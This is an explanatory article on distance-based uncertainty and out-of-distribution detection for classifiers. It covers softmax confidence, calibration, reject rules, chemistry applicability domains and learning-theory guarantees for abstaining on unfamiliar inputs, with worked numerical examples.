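# Distance-Based Uncertainty in Neural Networks: Knowing When an Input Is Unlike the Training Data

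## Features, confidence and distance: the background

A neural network classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image network only on automobiles and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The network labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence in those labels overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so confidence alone could not separate the two.

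Distance-based uncertainty methods are meant for such cases. They measure how far an input lies from the training examples, usually within the network's internal representation, and treat a large distance as a reason for doubt. An engineer can report the distance as a level of uncertainty, use it to withhold an answer, or use it to find the training examples most like the input. The trucks are called in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training data, and the dogs are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

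### From input to confidence

A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, compare each layer's output to a snapshot of the processing so far, more abstract at each step. The list that reaches the last layer is the feature vector, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. The last layer converts the feature vector into one score per class, usually by a weighted sum. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

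$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4 for "truck" and 1 for "automobile". Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the softmax probability of "truck" is 54.6/57.3, or about 95%. This largest probability is the softmax confidence. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so none is left for "neither". They depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 104 and 101 would also give 95%. The formula doesn't measure whether the feature vector resembles any from training, so confidence can stay high far from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

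### An ambiguous digit and a shoe

A digit classifier might receive a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, or a picture of a shoe. The scrawl carries aleatoric uncertainty because the image itself is ambiguous. Careful readers would disagree about it, and more training digits would not resolve the ambiguity. The shoe carries epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data or knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that the two terms come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge.

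Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested this contrast in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They created Dirty-MNIST by adding digits with several plausible labels to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For OOD inputs they used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing and shoes. Softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes, was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but ranged from low to high for the clothing images. When they trained networks on growing portions of Dirty-MNIST, the entropy stayed roughly constant while the density of training data in feature space rose. This fits the textbook account that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. They add that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for the clothing images, because it describes how often each label occurs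 for a given input, and no such frequencies exist outside the support (the region where the training distribution puts any probability).

The usual formal split imagines many versions of the network, with weights $\omega$, all compatible with the training data $D$:

$$\underbrace{H[Y \mid x, D]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H[Y \mid x, \omega]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[Y; \omega \mid x, D]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

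Here $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, which in this formula measures how much the versions' predictions differ. If every version gives the scrawl even odds of being a 4 or a 9, the total uncertainty is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If half the versions give the shoe a probability of 1 of being a 4 and the other half give it a probability of 1 of being a 9, the averaged prediction is still fifty-fifty and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

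More data reduces epistemic uncertainty about an input only if the data are informative about that input. Many textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but a million more digits would teach the classifier nothing about shoes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with a small example in which inputs take only the values 0 and 1. Every training example sits at 0, where the labels are coin flips, while the label at 1 equals a hidden bit that the training data never reveal. The epistemic term at 1 stays at one bit however many training examples arrive, yet a single labelled example at 1 removes it. In a noisy variant where a small share $\eta$ of the training draws land at 1, the uncertainty falls eventually, but $n$ examples reduce it by almost nothing unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$. Distance behaves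 in much the same way, since more digits barely shorten the distance from a shoe to its nearest training example, while one labelled shoe shortens it a great deal.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty; a record of the pen's movement might show whether the scrawl was a 4. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum by the disagreement measure above, but close to zero by a measure that counts the remaining models. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty by distance or density would say that it depends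 on how much training data lies near the input. *Position* also cites experiments in which a wide range of methods produced estimates of the two uncertainties with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. It seems safest to treat a distance as a measure of how much training data lies nearby, and to ask for further evidence before calling it epistemic uncertainty.

### Calibration, error detection and OOD detection

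People want several things from a confidence score, and a score can do well at one while being useless for another.

Calibration concerns whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then 80 should be right. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

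$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have an average confidence and accuracy of 0.70, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but a more accurate 110-layer network was substantially overconfident.

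Error detection means predicting whether the classifier's label for an input is wrong, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means predicting whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied the two problems together and proposed softmax confidence as a simple baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

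Detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are overlapping but different problems. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate this with a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it labels an ordinary bear "ape", it has made an error on an in-distribution input. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unlike that data, but the classifier may still label it correctly. If it does, flagging the ape counts as a success in a test of OOD detection and a false alarm in a test of error detection. A meerkat is both OOD and a certain error, since neither label fits. Jaeger and colleagues object that much OOD research promises to catch a classifier's failures but measures only whether a method spots outliers. This objection is fair when the purpose is to prevent wrong answers, but it has less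 force when someone wants to inspect every unfamiliar input regardless of its label, as in anomaly detection.

For both kinds of detection the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true detections against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that the score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the noise experiment, the digit classifier's 91% confidence on noise was far too high as a probability, but the AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 0.90 because real digits usually received even higher confidence. The same baseline did much worse when the new data resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel took a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested it on words from weblogs.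 Its average confidence was 93%, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it flags 90 of them correctly, along with 990 inputs that are not OOD.

A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for errors and correct answers. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking. *HalluScan* (2026) shows a similar mismatch in practice, in a comparison of methods for detecting false statements by language models. The best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance. Another method had a worse ECE, 0.372,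 but a better AUROC, 0.638.

### Coverage and selective risk

A system that may abstain, which usually means passing the case to a person or another system, needs measures that count both the answers it gives and the ones it withholds. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those answers. If $g(x_i)$ is the confidence score for input $i$, $\tau$ the threshold below which the system abstains, and $e_i$ equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then

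$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, g(x_i) \ge \tau} e_i}{\#\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}}$$

Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and abstains on 200 inputs that include 60 of the errors. Coverage is 80%. Of the 800 remaining answers, 40 are wrong, so selective risk is 5%, down from 10%. The system also withholds 140 correct answers. Abstaining on 200 inputs at random would have removed about 20 errors and left the risk at 10%, so the whole gain comes from how well the score ranks inputs by their likelihood of error. A perfect score would have reached zero risk at 90% coverage.

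Jaeger and colleagues stress that using a score this way requires no calibration. One can choose the threshold on held-out labelled data to meet a target, such as withholding 20% of cases, without treating the score as a probability.

### Conformal p-values

A raw distance has no natural scale; 8.1 may be large in one network's feature space and small in another's. Conformal prediction supplies a scale by ranking. It uses a calibration set, meaning labelled examples held out from training. Training examples would not do for this purpose, because they belong to the reference data themselves and would look unnaturally close to it. One computes the score $s_i$ of each of the $n$ calibration examples, with higher values meaning stranger, and then the score $s$ of the new input. The p-value is

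$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. Papernot and Frosst use a slightly simpler version, the share of calibration examples with a larger score.

The guarantee for this p-value requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank (ties aside), and a rule that flags every input with $p \le 0.05$ will flag at most 5% of such inputs on average. A shoe among digits violates the exchangeability assumption, and a very small p-value is evidence of such a violation. An ordinary p-value is much weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because an OOD input can also receive an ordinary score. The p-value is also not the probability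 that the input is in-distribution.

### The common recipe

In most distance-based methods, an engineer chooses a representation, often the feature vector before the last layer, and measures the distance from the new input to reference data, such as class averages or individual training examples. The engineer then converts the distance into a score and acts on it. For the shoe, the engineer might compute its feature vector, take the average distance to the ten nearest training digits, and find that only 2 of 999 calibration digits have an average distance at least as large. The p-value is 0.003, so the picture goes to a person instead of being classified as a 4.

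Mukhoti and colleagues argue that distance to the training data can indicate epistemic uncertainty because adding an input to the training set reduces its distance to that data and should also reduce the uncertainty about it. They add that the feature space must keep unlike inputs apart. As Li and colleagues point out, a network that learns only to tell automobiles from trucks need not learn the features that would distinguish a dog from both.

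## The older practice: reject rules and applicability domains

Engineers designed systems to withhold doubtful predictions long before neural networks became common. In 1957 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, proposed a rule for when such a machine should reject a character instead of identifying it. He analysed the rule further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

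### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing the case to a person costs $c$. If $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability of class $k$ given the input $x$, the best available answer has an expected cost of $1 - \max_k P(k \mid x)$. Rejection costs $c$ whatever the input, so the system should answer only when

$$\max_k P(k \mid x) \ge 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.3$, the system answers only if the most probable class has a probability of at least 0.7. With two classes, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so if $c$ is above 0.5 the system never rejects, because answering always has a lower expected loss than rejecting. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the rule for general costs, which is to abstain when the expected loss of the best answer exceeds the cost of rejection.

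If the probabilities are right, no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer inputs. Chow also showed that one can compute the error rate from the reject rate, without labels. Suppose raising $c$ from 0.20 to 0.21 lets the system answer another 1% of all inputs. Each of those answers has a 20% to 21% chance of being wrong, so they add about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Summing these steps from $c = 0$ up to the chosen $c$ gives the total error rate.

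*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave a better tradeoff between errors and rejections on remote-sensing images. With an overconfident network, like the 110-layer one that Guo and colleagues examined, Chow's rule would accept many cases that should go to a person.

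### Ambiguity and novelty

Even exact probabilities would not help with an input from outside the known classes. For example, two equally common classes might be normally distributed in the plane, with centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With $c = 0.3$, Chow's rule rejects only the points in an infinite vertical strip halfway between the centres, from 1.79 to 2.21 on the horizontal axis. It assigns every other point to one of the two classes, however far it is from both centres.

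The probability of the right-hand class is 0.9997 at the centre of the right-hand cloud, and exactly the same at (4, 30), thirty standard deviations above the centre. At (10, 0), also far from either cloud, it differs from 1 by only about $10^{-14}$. These probabilities are correct if the two classes are the only possible sources. Like softmax outputs, they must sum to one over the classes, so one class can have a probability near 1 even when the point is very unlikely under both.

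In 1993 Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson added a second test, which looks at how common inputs like $x$ are overall:

$$f(x) = \sum_k P(k)\, f(x \mid k), \qquad \text{reject if } f(x) < \delta$$

Here $f(x \mid k)$ is the density of class $k$ at $x$, and $\delta$ is a threshold. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit the pair with first using this density test. This test is usually called distance reject, and Chow's test is called ambiguity reject.

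With $\delta = 0.01$, the accepted area in the plane is shaped like a peanut. It extends about 2 units beyond the centres of the clouds and narrows at the waist to about 1.2 units above and below the axis. Chow's strip cuts across the waist, leaving two lobes where the system classifies points. The parts of the strip above and below the waist lie in the distance-reject region, so points there fail both tests. The density at (10, 0) is about $10^{-9}$, so the system now rejects that point despite its near-certain class probability.

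Le Capitaine and Frélicot note that the two cases are easier to tell apart when the class scores need not sum to one. In one of their examples, the score for each class is $\alpha/(\alpha + d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to a typical member of the class and $\alpha$ sets the scale. With $\alpha = 1$ and distances measured to the two centres, the point (10, 0) scores 0.01 for the left-hand class and 0.03 for the right-hand one. Both scores are low, whereas the class probabilities for this point were almost exactly 0 and 1.

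A distance reject flags a point as unfamiliar but doesn't identify what it is. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) faced this problem in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*. They had training data from only two converters, one fresh and one aged to the legal emission limit, and producing more would have required long and expensive runs on engine test benches. A distance reject would have labelled both a half-worn converter, which is still acceptable, and one worn beyond the limit as unknown. They therefore defined one region of the feature space between the two classes and another beyond the aged class, and treated each region as an extra class with a uniform density. A converter in the first region was presumably good, and one in the second was presumably worse than the limit. This required outside knowledge of how converters age.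 They also had to choose the shape of each region, which they admit becomes difficult in many dimensions. They had not yet measured the false-alarm rates.

### Early neural versions and one-class boundaries

Martin Hellman's 1970 nearest-neighbour rule applied Chow's idea without a formula for the probabilities. The system finds the $k$ training examples nearest to the input and answers only if enough of them share a label. With $k = 2$, it rejects the input whenever the two nearest examples have different labels. Although the rule uses distances to find the neighbours, it is an ambiguity reject because it then counts only their labels and ignores how far away they are. A shoe whose two nearest training digits are both 4s is still classified as a 4.

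Radial basis function networks offered a more direct check on distance. Each hidden unit has a centre in the input space, and its output falls from 1 at the centre towards 0 with distance. Three widths away, a Gaussian unit's output is about 0.01. Far from all the centres, every unit's output is close to 0, but the network still produces a number that looks like any other prediction. In 1992 Leonard, Kramer and Ungar built a version that also reported the local density of the training data and an error estimate from nearby training examples. A low density indicated that the network was extrapolating.

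In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed a check that works with any network. Training minimises the average error over the training distribution, so it puts almost no constraint on the network's output in regions where that distribution has almost no probability. Bishop fitted a separate density estimate to the training inputs and treated new inputs with a low density as novel. He applied this to a network that monitored the flow in oil pipelines.

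Estimating a density takes a lot of data when the inputs have many dimensions, so one-class methods fit only a boundary around the training examples. David Tax and Robert Duin's support vector data description fits the smallest sphere that contains most of them. A mathematical transformation called a kernel lets the sphere correspond to a curved boundary in the original space. The user chooses the kernel's width and roughly what share of training examples may fall outside the boundary, such as 5%. The boundary wraps tightly around individual examples when the width is very small and becomes a single smooth blob when it is very large.

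### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists developed the same idea for quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. They call the region where a model's predictions can be trusted its applicability domain. According to *PROFIS*, a method for designing collections of candidate molecules, a prediction may be unreliable because the molecule is far from the training examples or because it is close to the boundary between classes. These two cases match the two kinds of reject.

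The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made the applicability domain part of their regulatory guidance in November 2004. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five things that should accompany a model submitted to a regulator. One is "a defined domain of applicability"; the others are a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, measures of performance and, if possible, an interpretation in terms of chemical or biological mechanism. The principles are not themselves legally binding.

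The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) advises regulators to normally disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the model's applicability domain. They may make an exception if, for example, nobody can test the substance and they still need a number. Predictions for substances near the boundary need a separate judgement of reliability. The *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* from COM, Britain's advisory committee on mutagenicity, also recommends that a substance fall within the model's domain.

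The framework gives the example of models that search a molecule for fragments associated with toxicity. If the training data had no information about a fragment, such a model may predict no effect, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

As the framework notes, a narrower domain generally gives better performance figures, so a developer could improve a model's reported accuracy just by shrinking its domain. Like selective risk, accuracy inside a domain should be judged together with coverage.

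### Boxes, hulls, distances and densities

The OECD does not prescribe how to draw the boundary of a model's applicability domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, offers 11 methods, most of them based on shapes, distances or densities.

The simplest applicability domain is a bounding box, which accepts a molecule if each of its measured properties falls within the range seen in training. The check is easy to explain, but it ignores how the properties vary together. If the training points all lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (10, 10), the box still accepts (0, 10), which is far from all of them. In high dimensions, corners take up most of the box. A ball that just fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills about 0.25% of it. Rotating the box to follow the main directions of variation fixes the diagonal case, but the box still includes empty space when the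 points form a curved or hollow shape.

The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take around points on a table. It cuts off the empty corners, but if the molecules form two separate families, it also covers the gap between them, and a single odd molecule can stretch it a long way. With many dimensions, the hull excludes almost all new inputs. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that every test image lay outside the hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the distances from the hull ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter.

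Distance to the average training example works well when the training data form a single round cluster. It works badly for two clusters, because the average falls in the empty space between them. Distance to the nearest training examples can handle data of any shape, but the result depends on the choice of distance, the scaling of each property, the number of neighbours and the cut-off. If the method uses only one neighbour, a single stray training molecule makes everything around it look well covered.

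A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training example and adds them together. It can leave the gap between two clusters outside the domain and give less weight to an isolated example. But the user must choose the width of the bumps, and the amount of data needed for a good estimate rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

It is also hard to say which boundary is correct. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) tests its domains against several definitions of what counts as inside. One labels materials as chemically similar or dissimilar to the training set, which takes extensive expertise. The others use statistics of the trained model, such as the size of its errors. The paper treats every resulting domain as approximate.

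### Leverage

QSAR modellers often use a measure from linear regression called leverage. For a straight line fitted to $n$ training inputs, the leverage at $x$ is

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the training inputs. For inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3 and $S = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10$. At the edge of the data, $h(5) = 0.2 + 4/10 = 0.6$. Further out, $h(9) = 0.2 + 36/10 = 3.8$.

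The usual warning limit is $3p/n$, where $p$ is the number of fitted parameters. A line has two, a slope and an intercept, so the limit here is 1.2. The leverages of the training points always add up to $p$ (here 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2), so the limit is three times their average. The domain runs from about −0.16 to 6.16, so 5 is inside and 9 is well outside.

If the true relationship is a straight line with constant noise, the variance of the fitted line at $x$ is the noise variance times the leverage $h(x)$, so the line's standard error at 9 is about 2.5 times what it is at 5. If the true relationship bends after 5, the error at 9 may be far larger, but the leverage there will still be 3.8.

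Leverage also fails to detect gaps in the training data. With training inputs 0, 1, 9 and 10, leverage is lowest at 5, four units from the nearest training input, because it measures distance from the mean relative to the data's overall spread. With several properties, leverage becomes a form of Mahalanobis distance, which later researchers applied to the feature spaces of neural networks.

### Does a tight domain forbid useful extrapolation?

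People searching for new drugs or materials often want something unlike anything already tested, so a strict applicability domain could exclude the most interesting candidates. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns* that finding high-performance materials and molecules means looking for property values outside the known range.

*Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, a February 2024 post by the drug-discovery company Variational AI, shows how much a domain can exclude. Chemists often compare two molecules by Tanimoto distance, which is roughly the fraction of their combined fragments that only one of them contains. If two molecules have 50 different fragments between them and share 20, the distance is 0.6. Typical domains extend to a distance of 0.4 or 0.6 from the training data. For common drug targets in the kinase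 family of enzymes, the company found that the vast majority of drug-like molecules are more than 0.6 from any tested compound.

The same post gives good evidence for having a domain. Across 37 kinase targets, prediction error rose with distance from the training set, for methods ranging from simple neighbour averages to deep learning and under several definitions of distance. Predicted potency was typically off by a factor of about 3 close to the training data, rising to 10 and then about 26 further out. Variational AI argues that even predictions with a 26-fold error can separate a potent molecule from an inactive one. If so, the right cut-off depends on the decision, and a first screening can use a wider domain than a choice between two good candidates.

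Other molecular studies mostly also find higher errors on molecules unlike the training data. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 150 model-task combinations, and even the best model's average error was three times as high out of distribution as in distribution. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) ranks test molecules by distance to their nearest training molecule and finds lower errors among the closest ones, but describes the benefit as modest.

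*A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* found no steady decline in performance on PFAS, a large group of fluorinated chemicals, as compounds became less similar to the training data. The AUROC was 0.737, 0.724, 0.730 and 0.759, from the least similar quarter of compounds to the most similar. However, the test covered a limited range of distances because each compound's close relatives had been removed from training. The paper warns against using the result to justify extrapolation. Of 20,793 untested compounds, only 12.2% had an average similarity of at least 0.5 to their five nearest training compounds, while the median compound in the test had about 0.45.

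A domain check can also warn that a model's own uncertainty estimates may be unreliable. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, estimated uncertainty with conformal prediction for numerical properties and a related method for classes. Both methods rely on new molecules resembling the calibration data. The researchers tested the methods on molecules measured later than the training set or taken from different structural clusters, and used a nearest-neighbour check to sort these molecules by whether they fell inside the domain. In most cases, the stated uncertainty matched the actual errors better inside the domain than outside it.

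Variational AI examined an image classifier that chose the right label among 1,000 classes for 80.9% of images. The probability it gave to the correct class was unrelated to the pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training image. The company concludes that applicability domains are irrelevant to conventional machine learning. I would draw the narrower conclusion that pixel values are a poor basis for measuring distance. By that measure, two photographs of Persian cats are no closer on average than photographs of a cat and an electric fan, so the nearest training image is a poor guide to the right label.

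*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology* makes a related point about the convex hull. The test photographs lie outside the hull of the training images, but so may X-rays and handwritten digits, and nobody expects a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to label those. An image classifier's scope is limited, but finding the limit requires a space where distance depends more on what the images show.

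## What abstaining outside the support can guarantee

Chemists usually judge an applicability domain by measuring whether a model's errors are lower inside it. Learning theorists ask what they can prove before seeing any test labels. They want to bound both the errors and the needless abstentions of a system that may abstain, even when test inputs can come from anywhere.

### Why ordinary guarantees lapse

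Suppose a classifier gets all 1,000 of its training examples right. If it were wrong on a set of inputs that made up 1% of the training distribution, the chance that none of the 1,000 examples fell in that set would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so errors that common would almost certainly have shown up in training.

The full argument has to cover every classifier training might have picked, so the guarantee also depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is. The usual measure is the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. For classifiers that label one interval of a line positive and everything else negative, $v$ is 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one. A classifier that fits $n$ training examples perfectly has an error rate of at most about $v/n$ on new inputs from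 the same distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This argument does not guarantee accuracy on inputs that were rare in training. A set that makes up 0.01% of the training distribution has a 90% chance of containing none of the 1,000 training examples, so the classifier could be wrong on the whole set. That would add only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate on the training distribution, but if half the test inputs fell in the set, the test error rate would be at least 50%. If no input is more than 20 times as probable in testing as in training, the error rate can rise at most 20-fold. No such bound holds when test inputs fall outside the support.

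One can still bound the test error by adding terms for the shift:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \lambda + \text{discrepancy}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the family achieves. The discrepancy measures how much more the chosen classifier can disagree with other members of the family on test inputs than on training inputs. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the first term by changing the training objective, but $\lambda$ remains. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy, but estimating $\lambda$ generally requires test labels. Inputs alone will not reveal whether the correct label for a given input has changed since training. Most of the guarantees below therefore assume covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of inputs changes.

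### Conservative classifiers

The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor worked out when a system should abstain if it knows how probable each input is in training and in testing. She called the result a conservative classifier. Let $c(x) \ge 0$ be the unknown cost of relying on the classifier for input $x$. The training data show that the expected cost on training inputs is at most 1, and the system knows nothing else about $c$. Abstaining has a fixed cost $\alpha$, as in Chow's rule. A policy $\pi(x)$ gives the probability of using the classifier on $x$, and it must keep the expected test cost of doing so within a budget $d$ for every possible cost function:

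$$\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\pi(x)\,c(x) \le d \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,c(x) \le 1$$

The worst cost function for a given $x$ puts all the cost on that one input. The cost there can be as high as $1/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, since that makes the expected training cost exactly 1. The expected test cost is then $\pi(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so the budget requires

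$$\pi(x) \le d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

Meeting this bound at every input is also enough, because then $\sum_x p_{\text{test}}\,\pi\,c \le d \sum_x p_{\text{train}}\,c \le d$. The policy that uses the classifier as often as the budget allows is therefore

$$\pi(x) = \min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\}$$

For example, if an input has probability 0.01 in training and 0.2 in testing, and $d = 2$, the policy uses the classifier on it with probability 2 × 0.01/0.2 = 0.1. The classifier's loss on this input could be as high as 100, but the system would incur it in only 2% of test cases, for an expected loss of 2. If the system always used the classifier, the expected loss could be 20. For an input outside the training support, the formula gives zero, so the system always abstains.

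A larger budget means fewer abstentions and more exposure to errors. Taylor chooses $d$ to minimise the total worst-case cost:

$$\alpha \sum_x \max\{0,\; p_{\text{test}}(x) - d\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\} + d$$

Suppose abstaining incurs a loss of 10. The remaining inputs have a total probability of 0.99 in training and 0.8 in testing, and the ratio of test to training probability is the same for each of them. Always answering has a worst-case loss of 20, and always abstaining has a loss of 10. A budget of 2 reduces the total loss to 3.8, and the best budget, about 0.81, reduces it to 2.7.

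Taylor lists several weaknesses. The system needs an accurate prediction of the test inputs. It also sometimes uses the classifier on inputs it has good reason to distrust, like the 10% above, which she takes as a sign of a problem with the approach. The policy may also be too cautious, since a classifier can work well on distributions other than the one it was trained on. The analysis assumes that the total loss is the sum of the losses on each input, and it doesn't cover systems whose answers affect which inputs come next.

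Timestamps can also make the system abstain on almost every test input. If each input includes its date, every test input is later than all the training inputs, so it has zero probability under the training distribution. Taylor suggests that further constraints on the classifier might prevent this.

### Abstaining where consistent classifiers disagree

The timestamp problem arises because the worst case allows the classifier to fail on any input, including one that differs from a training example only in its date. If the correct label cannot depend on the date, last year's examples cover this year's inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of knowledge by assuming that the correct labelling belongs to a known family of classifiers. Its system also receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain.

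The simplest case is an interval on a line. Suppose the training data have positive examples at 3, 4 and 6 and negative examples at 1 and 9. The true interval must start between 1 and 3 and end between 6 and 9. The system can abstain in those two gaps and make no errors anywhere else. It can label an input at 50 negative, however far that is from the training data, because any interval containing both 6 and 50 would also contain the negative example at 9.

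Abstaining wherever the training labels leave any doubt can be far too cautious. If every training example is negative, a small interval of positives could still lie between any two neighbouring examples, so the label of any new input is uncertain. Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that such a rule can reject every test input even when the training and test distributions are identical.

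The unlabelled test inputs help the system decide which inputs to reject. Suppose one gap contains 200 of 1,000 test inputs and no other gap contains more than 5. The system rejects those 200 because so many fall in one gap, even if none looks odd by itself, and labels the rest negative. It makes at most 5 errors, because the true interval has to fit inside a single gap.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ as usual. It then searches the family for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test set. Each round rejects more than that fraction, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

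The true labelling also agrees with $h$ on the training examples. If $h$ were wrong on accepted inputs that make up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, the true labelling would be a reason to continue the search. So when the algorithm stops, these errors make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test set. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new inputs from the training distribution.

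Goldwasser and colleagues call this goal PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. It limits errors on $Q$ but counts rejections on $P$, because rejecting most test inputs may be right if they are strange enough. Both rates shrink roughly as $\sqrt{v/n}$. With $v = 10$ and a million examples of each kind, the rejection rate on $P$ is guaranteed to be at most about 3.4%, and the error rate on $Q$ at most twice that. They prove that in some cases no method can improve on $\sqrt{v/n}$ by more than logarithmic factors, so protection against arbitrary test inputs requires much more data than the usual $v/n$ rate would.

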